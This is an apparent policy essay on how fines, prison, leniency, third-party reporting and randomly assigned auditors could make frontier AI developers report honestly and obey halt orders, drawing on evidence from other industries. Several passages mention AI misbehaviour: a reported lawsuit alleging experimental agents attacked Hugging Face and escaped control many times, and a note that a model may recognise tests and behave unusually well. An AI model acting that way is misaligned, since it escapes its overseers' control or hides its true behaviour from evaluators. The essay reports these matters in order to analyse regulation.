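The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits how high the penalties can go. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash that he hadn't reported. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be an excessive fine, because the money was lawful and his only crime was failing to report it. An AI developer would certainly cite the case against a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars for one false statement. The government would have a good answer if the statement had hidden a catastrophic risk. The Court also hasn't settled whether the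 ban protects companies.

A more serious flaw is that the bills make it cheaper to lie than to defy an order. A large developer that truthfully reports a dangerous incident may receive a halt order that costs it $25 million a day. If it conceals the incident, it risks a penalty of $2 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act if it is caught. A false confirmation that a model is off would probably fall under the $20 million maximum, because the duty to confirm is part of the emergency-order rules. The same maximum should apply to any lie that hides the grounds for an order.

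### What the fine leaves out

A defiant company risks more than a fine. A court can order it to comply and increase the sanctions for contempt until it does, so its managers can't plan on paying a fixed amount for each day of defiance. Under the FRONTIER Act, the people responsible for a wilful breach of a halt order can also go to prison. Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine, so one who would risk $300 million of the company's money may not risk a 5 percent chance of several years in prison.

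Customers may leave as well. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At third-quarter rates, losing an average-sized customer of those five would cost about $9 million a day, almost as much as the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty, and the loss could continue after the halt order ended. Investors could lose even more. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic was targeting a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock-market debut, and a 1 percent fall from that would be $14 billion.

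These losses deter defiance only to the extent that they exceed the losses from obeying. A bank that depends on a model under a halt order may be more likely to leave a developer that switches it off than one that keeps it running. Investors may also sell their shares because of the halt itself.

### Private suits and punitive damages

If the model harms someone while the developer is defying a halt order, victims can sue for their losses, and the developer will have trouble persuading a jury that it was careful. Defying the order would also be strong evidence of recklessness, and American courts normally require at least recklessness before they add punitive damages to compensation.

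In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that show a developer was also risking a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. Courts could award these damages even if the developer wasn't reckless. Since the developer couldn't be made to pay after such a catastrophe, it would in effect pay for the risk in advance.

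Suppose a flaw in a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $1 million of it. Suppose the same flaw also has a one in ten chance of causing an accident that costs a hospital $50 million. If a court would add $990 million in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected cost would rise by $99 million, the part of the disaster's expected harm that it would not otherwise pay.

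This clever approach lets the law respond to a near miss, but a court would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. A small change in that estimate would change the award by hundreds of millions of dollars. The punitive damages are also about 20 times the hospital's loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. Weil's best reply is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court allowed a jury to consider potential as well as actual harm.

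The approach also does nothing about a lie or a breach that injures nobody. It would supplement the daily penalties, not replace them.

### Companies that can't pay

A penalty larger than a company's assets deters it no more than one equal to its assets. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) how this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a developer has $800 million, and a $20 million safety measure would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The measure would prevent $100 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $800 million, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by just $8 million. Since that is less than the measure costs, the developer has no financial reason to pay for it.

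Daily fines have a similar limit. At $10 million a day, Tarn would run out of money after 80 days, and further fines would cost its shareholders nothing. Tarn might even keep the model running in the hope that some success would rescue the company.

The largest developers can afford the fines. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That would pay the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for a single continuing violation for about 36 years. But it wouldn't cover a $1 trillion disaster, and Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that AI could lead to new bioweapons.

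One remedy is to make developers carry insurance, so that an insurer with more money has a reason to check their precautions. But insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe they can't price, and they often can't lawfully cover a penalty for deliberate wrongdoing. For the worst risks, checking precautions in advance makes more sense than threatening a company with a bill it can't pay.

### Races and developers abroad

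The calculations so far are based on 30 days of defiance being worth 30 days of profit. An executive who thinks the first company to build a much better model will dominate the industry would value those days far more. If defiance raised the company's chance of winning a $1.4 trillion prize by 0.05 percentage points, its expected value would be $700 million, more than the maximum penalty for the month under either bill.

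Some developers describe their business as a race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. He also concludes that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. This is a commentator's summary, and it isn't evidence that Anthropic would defy an order. In June the company did more than the government's order required.

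Ordering every leading developer to stop at once would reduce the incentive to defy the order, since no company would fall behind by obeying. When only one company receives an order, prison is probably a better deterrent than a fine, because winning the AI race wouldn't shorten a prison sentence. But the threat of prison may not deter an executive who expects the winner to be too important to prosecute.

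Penalties are weakest against a developer with no staff or property in the United States. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials investigate abroad where the law allows it, but foreign courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties. The government can still block the developer's access to American chips and customers, as it blocked Megaspeed's supplies. A developer that needs neither can ignore an American order and may attract customers from an American rival that obeys.

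### Whether heavy penalties discourage testing

The main argument against raising the penalties is that developers may respond by learning less about their models. Suppose a test costs Tarn $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a dangerous ability. If Tarn reports the danger and the government halts the model for 45 days, Tarn loses up to $123 million in sales. The expected cost of testing is therefore up to about $13 million. If Tarn hides the danger instead, it risks a penalty for knowingly lying. Skipping the test is cheapest, and a higher penalty for lying makes skipping it more attractive.

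A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell found a similar effect in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, companies that must disclose what they learn may investigate less than companies that can keep bad news to themselves. The effect disappears if a company must pay for the harm its product does whether or not it knew of the danger, because ignorance then does not reduce what it owes. This is an argument for strict liability for harm, at least for companies that can pay.

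The objection applies mostly to tests and incident reports. A developer needs to know how much computing it is paying for, so it will keep counting even if the penalty for a false total is heavy. Penalties for defying a halt order apply only after the company has received the order, so they discourage candour only indirectly, by giving the company more reason to hide information that could lead to an order.

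The most direct remedy is to require the tests. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers of advanced AI would have to join an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and could not release a model without taking part. The department could demand the model's code, weights and training data. Government teams and, where feasible, independent assessors would try to get past the model's safeguards, so Tarn couldn't avoid bad results by choosing not to test. After two weeks, the minimum fine for refusing would exceed the $13 million that Tarn expected the test to cost.

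The minimum fine suits companies of Tarn's size better than the largest developers, which could pay a year of it, $365 million, out of two or three days' revenue. A judge could impose more, since the bill sets no maximum, and the ban on release matters more than the fine. But the ban covers only access outside the developer's custody, so a company that refused testing could keep using its model internally while paying the daily fine. Collecting many companies' weights in one department would also create a tempting target for thieves. Mandatory tests can't find dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and for those the government still depends on what developers choose to investigate.

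### Leniency for companies that confess

Louis Kaplow and Shavell offer another answer in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). An offender who confesses would pay slightly less than its expected penalty if it kept quiet. Suppose the penalty for a false report is $100 million and Tarn thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being caught, so its expected penalty is $20 million. If the penalty after a confession is $19 million, Tarn can expect to save $1 million by confessing.

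Tarn still expects to pay $19 million if it lies, so the law deters it almost as well as before. The government learns the truth without paying for an investigation and can spend the money on companies that haven't confessed. It also gains time, which in AI may be worth more than the money. If a developer admits on the second day that thieves have copied its weights, officials have a chance to warn likely targets.

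If confessing removed the whole penalty, Tarn could lie, sell its model for a year and confess when an investigator called. The penalty should therefore rise the longer a company waits to confess, and rise sharply once the government has started asking questions. It should be lowest for a company that finds an honest error and corrects it at once.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for leniency. The AI Kill Switch Act would give credit for voluntary disclosure but doesn't specify how much. A lawyer advising Tarn couldn't recommend confessing to a breach in return for an unknown discount. Congress should put a figure in the statute, such as an 80 percent reduction in the penalty if the company reports within a week of the breach.

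Even a fixed discount might not persuade Tarn to confess, because a confession to the Commerce Department could help a state attorney general, a European regulator or a victim's lawyer bring a separate case. The executive who approved the lie may also be the person who decides whether the company confesses, and a confession that saved it millions could send him to prison. The decision should therefore belong to directors who had no part in the false report.

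## What other industries show about penalties and honest reporting

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have penalised an AI developer under a frontier AI law for a false report or for defying a halt order. Evidence on whether penalties would make Tarn Labs report honestly or switch off its model therefore has to come from how paper mills, factories, mines and taxpayers have responded to fines, inspections and orders.

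### The first cases against AI developers

The closest example of a penalty case is California's suit against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and sued it on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how well it isolated and monitored its experimental models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew of.

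These allegations are unproven. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's response that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not Senate Bill 53. State officials had already said the attack didn't meet Senate Bill 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The unfair-competition law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but Bonta also wants the court to take OpenAI's profits from the practices he objects to and order the company to change those practices.

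Senate Bill 53 might still apply to something else OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to follow its own safety framework.

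The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, a few weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step before any formal proceedings.

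*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as letting developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. Research on other industries suggests that this checking matters more than the size of the fine.

### Fines and publicity

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined dozens of studies of offending by companies. New laws alone and punishment alone had mostly small or uncertain effects. Combining measures, such as inspections, penalties and advice, reduced offending more consistently.

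This doesn't prove punishment is useless. Officials tend to punish the worst companies, so the punished ones can look worse than the rest even when the punishment has improved them. The review also averaged across very different kinds of offence, such as price-fixing and pollution, and the average may not be accurate for either.

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward tracked water pollution from more than 200 large American paper mills. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this drop came from what they call the regulator's reputation. Mills saw the regulator fine somebody and concluded that it was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

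Shimshack and Ward counted violations from the mills' own reports, so fines could in theory have led the mills to falsify reports instead of polluting less. That probably isn't the main reason reported violations fell, because falsifying such a report is a crime that can bring prison, while exceeding a pollution limit usually brings a fine at most. But the AI bills can penalize lying less than defying an order, so a tough regulator could get reports of fewer violations without getting safer models.

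Publicity can deter violations better than a fine. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. These workplaces were otherwise much alike, so the press releases probably caused any difference. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations. The regulator would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same reduction.

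Johnson found signs that employers were worried about how their workers would react. AI developers should share this worry, since they depend on engineers who can easily find another job. If the government announced in a press release that Tarn had lied about its safety tests, it would spend almost nothing, and no statute caps the damage to the company. A press release would work less well on a company whose staff already know about the lie and don't mind.

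Some evidence also supports leniency towards companies that confess. In 1993 the US Justice Department began offering automatic leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward before an investigation. Nathan Miller estimated, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), that the change cut cartel formation by 59 percent and raised detection by 62 percent. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so these figures depend heavily on his model.

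The bigger difficulty is that cartel members confess partly because they fear another member will confess first. Tarn has no such fear if it lies alone. But if its cloud provider altered a usage record to help it, offering leniency only to the first company to confess would give each a reason to confess before the other does.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on honest reporting took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

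Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the system for half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
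3. Engineers from an independent agency returned, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its figures matched theirs.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. Many of the invented readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than an implausibly clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report compliance.

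Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the plant didn't pay them. That makes it hard to attribute the old results to a few dishonest auditors. Plants responded to the new system by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

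The FRONTIER Act resembles the old system in Gujarat because a developer would choose and pay its own private auditor. California's new rules on AI auditors leave this problem largely unsolved. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must register by 2029, may not evaluate their own earlier work, and must refuse a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A fee from a client that can hire another auditor next year is surely such an interest. California also doesn't require audits, so a developer that expects a bad result can skip the audit.

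Congress could copy most of the experiment at little cost. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that all large developers pay into, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order a repeat for very large developers, but auditors will take more care if repeats are routine.

Repeating a test on an AI model is in one way easier than repeating one on a factory. A chimney's emissions change from week to week, while a second team can test an exact copy of the model the first team tested. The second team could quickly discover that Tarn's auditor had invented a result. But if the model recognises the test and behaves unusually well, it may do so both times, giving both teams the same misleading result. The second team should therefore write some of its own tests.

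Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced all the parts together. They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists reported another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the inspection rate at some plants by adding random inspections. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on random visits than on visits that officials had chosen themselves. Random checks are a good way to keep auditors honest, but officials should also be free to inspect Tarn when they suspect it.

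### Income that somebody else reports

Auditors examine what a company has already claimed. A government can also collect the same information from a third party, as it does for most income tax. An employer tells the tax authority what it paid, so the authority can easily catch an employee who reports less. It is harder to catch a plumber who underreports cash payments, because no employer reports them.

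In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax authority to compare evasion on income that third parties also report with evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. According to the 2010 version of the paper, people failed to declare 0.3 percent of the income that third parties had also reported and 37 percent of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2 percent.

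NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) concludes that evasion is low in rich countries mainly because cheating is difficult, and less because people are reluctant to cheat. The comparison between employees and plumbers has a weakness, because people aren't assigned to these jobs at random, and those who become plumbers might be more willing to cheat. But the randomised parts of the experiment also suggest that the chance of detection matters. Kleven and colleagues found that people declared more of their self-reported income after an audit or a letter threatening one, particularly if the letter gave a high probability of an audit.

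US Internal Revenue Service estimates for 2014 to 2016 follow the same pattern. Americans failed to report about 1 percent of wages but about 55 percent of the income on which the agency receives little or no information from anyone else.

Training compute could be more like wages than like a plumber's cash, because Tarn's cloud provider has a record of the chip-hours it billed. Danish taxpayers receive a return with their wages already filled in. The Commerce Department could likewise send Tarn a form that shows the chip-hours its provider reported, and ask what Tarn did with them. Tarn would then know, before it wrote anything, that its false total would be obvious. Chip sellers could similarly report what they sold to developers that own their data centres.

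Checking one report against another works only if the second source has little reason to help the first one lie. Large employers rarely conspire with their staff to evade tax, partly because hundreds of people would have to keep the secret. A cloud provider has few customers of Tarn's size and may own shares in some of them. Congress should make the provider liable for its own false report, and the provider should send its figures to the government without showing them to Tarn first.

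A dishonest company may also switch to falsifying a number that nobody else reports. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied companies in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue was lower than other records showed. The companies raised their declared revenue to match, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so they paid hardly any more tax.

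Tarn could do something similar by accepting the provider's figure but claiming that most of the chips were answering customers' questions. The provider could check part of that claim, because a busy chatbot sends a steady stream of data out of the building and a training run doesn't. But only Tarn has the results of its danger tests, so the provider's records wouldn't help there. Those results are like the plumber's cash, and auditors and repeated tests are a better way to check them than third-party reports.

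### Unpaid fines and closed mines

Penalties can't deter a company that doesn't pay them. In 2014 reporters from NPR and *Mine Safety and Health News* examined about 20 years of federal records and found that some 2,700 American mine owners, about 7 percent of the industry, owed nearly $70 million in overdue safety penalties. While they owed the money, inspectors found more than 130,000 further violations at their mines, and the injury rate there was about 50 percent higher than at mines whose owners paid.

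Unpaid fines probably didn't cause most of those extra injuries. An owner who is short of money may neglect both the fine and the roof supports, and a careless one may neglect both even when he can afford them. But the figures suggest that the companies most in need of deterrence are the least likely to be deterred, as one would expect if the people running them thought like Donald Blankenship.

The average debt was only about $26,000, so the government was failing to collect fairly small sums. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would impose the penalties, and courts have stronger means of collecting them than agencies do. Congress could also bar a developer from releasing a new model while it owes an overdue penalty.

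Mining law also has something close to a halt order. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order people out of the affected part of a mine, and an operator who knowingly refuses to comply commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Prosecutions are rare, which could mean that operators nearly always obey or that prosecutors seldom pursue a misdemeanour. The true rate of defiance is unknown because official statistics don't distinguish mines that obeyed from mines that secretly worked a closed section and weren't caught.

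A closed mine is also much easier to monitor than a suspended model. Anyone who keeps operating the mine has to bring coal to the surface, and dozens of miners will know about it, whereas Tarn's engineers can use their copy of the model from their desks. Defiance is therefore likely to be more common with private copies of models than in mining, unless somebody inspects the machines they run on.

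Sometimes the government doesn't act. The Mine Act of 1977 let the Labor Department ask a federal court to restrain an operator whose pattern of violations endangered miners. The department first used this power 33 years later, in November 2010, against a Massey mine in Kentucky. Seven months earlier, there had been an explosion at another Massey mine, Upper Big Branch. Massey soon announced that it would close the Kentucky mine, so the power seems to have worked well once officials tried it.

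### Applying the evidence to AI developers

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, while Gujarat's regulator oversaw thousands of plants. The small number is a bigger problem for random checks than for fines and publicity. Every leading developer would learn of a large fine against Tarn the same day, so the fine should still have the effect on other companies that Shimshack and Ward found. But if six developers each submit one report a year and officials re-test a fifth of the reports, they will re-test only about one a year. Repeating a few tests from every report would be better.

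The auditors' conflict of interest is worse in a small industry. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one plant as a client could find another, but an AI auditor with three clients would lose about a third of its income if one left. So the case for assigning auditors and paying them from a pool is stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat.

The findings on fines apply least to companies that stand to gain hundreds of millions of dollars. A paper mill can often comply by maintaining its equipment properly, which costs less than a credible fine. A developer ordered to halt may lose more each day than the largest daily penalty in either federal bill, and nothing in the study of paper mills suggests that it would obey just because the regulator had fined another company.

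The Danish result should hold up better. Kleven and colleagues found that higher tax rates increased evasion only a little, so the gain from lying mattered much less than whether anyone else reported the income. That is encouraging, although the difference between two tax rates is tiny compared with the difference between selling a frontier model and switching it off. A third-party report makes a lie hard to sustain even when the lie is worth a fortune, but Tarn could then afford to pay someone at the cloud provider to change the record. The alleged scheme at Super Micro, in which a co-founder helped customers deceive his own company's compliance staff, shows why officials need more than one outside source.

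Rare disasters are harder to learn from than pollution or injuries. Johnson could count violations at thousands of workplaces and see whether they fell. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year. Even if penalties did nothing, there would be a 90 percent chance of five years without a catastrophe, and officials might conclude that the policy had worked. They can measure how well penalties deter frequent breaches, such as late reports or failed re-tests, but they will have to infer the effect on catastrophes.

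All of these studies also report averages, which are the wrong measure when one company can do irreversible damage. Getting 93 percent of mines to pay their fines would be a fairly good result for a regulator, but it might be a disaster if only 93 percent of developers obeyed a halt order. Evidence that penalties usually work therefore doesn't remove the need to check that each model under a halt order is actually off.

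The effect that Shimshack and Ward found depends on a record of enforcement, and AI regulators have almost none. The first few cases will therefore matter more than their size suggests. Other developers will also notice if one of them lies about a dangerous model and settles for a trivial sum. California's suit against OpenAI may help to build a reputation for enforcement if the state can prove its claims, even though the suit rests on older laws.

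New regulators can ask for honest reports before they have built a reputation, though. Auditors in Gujarat became more truthful within two years, under a regulator that had considered the old audits useless and barely read them. The Danish letters affected people who had never been audited, because the letters told them how likely an audit was. The Under Secretary could send every large developer a similar letter saying that a second team will repeat part of its next safety tests, and then send the team.
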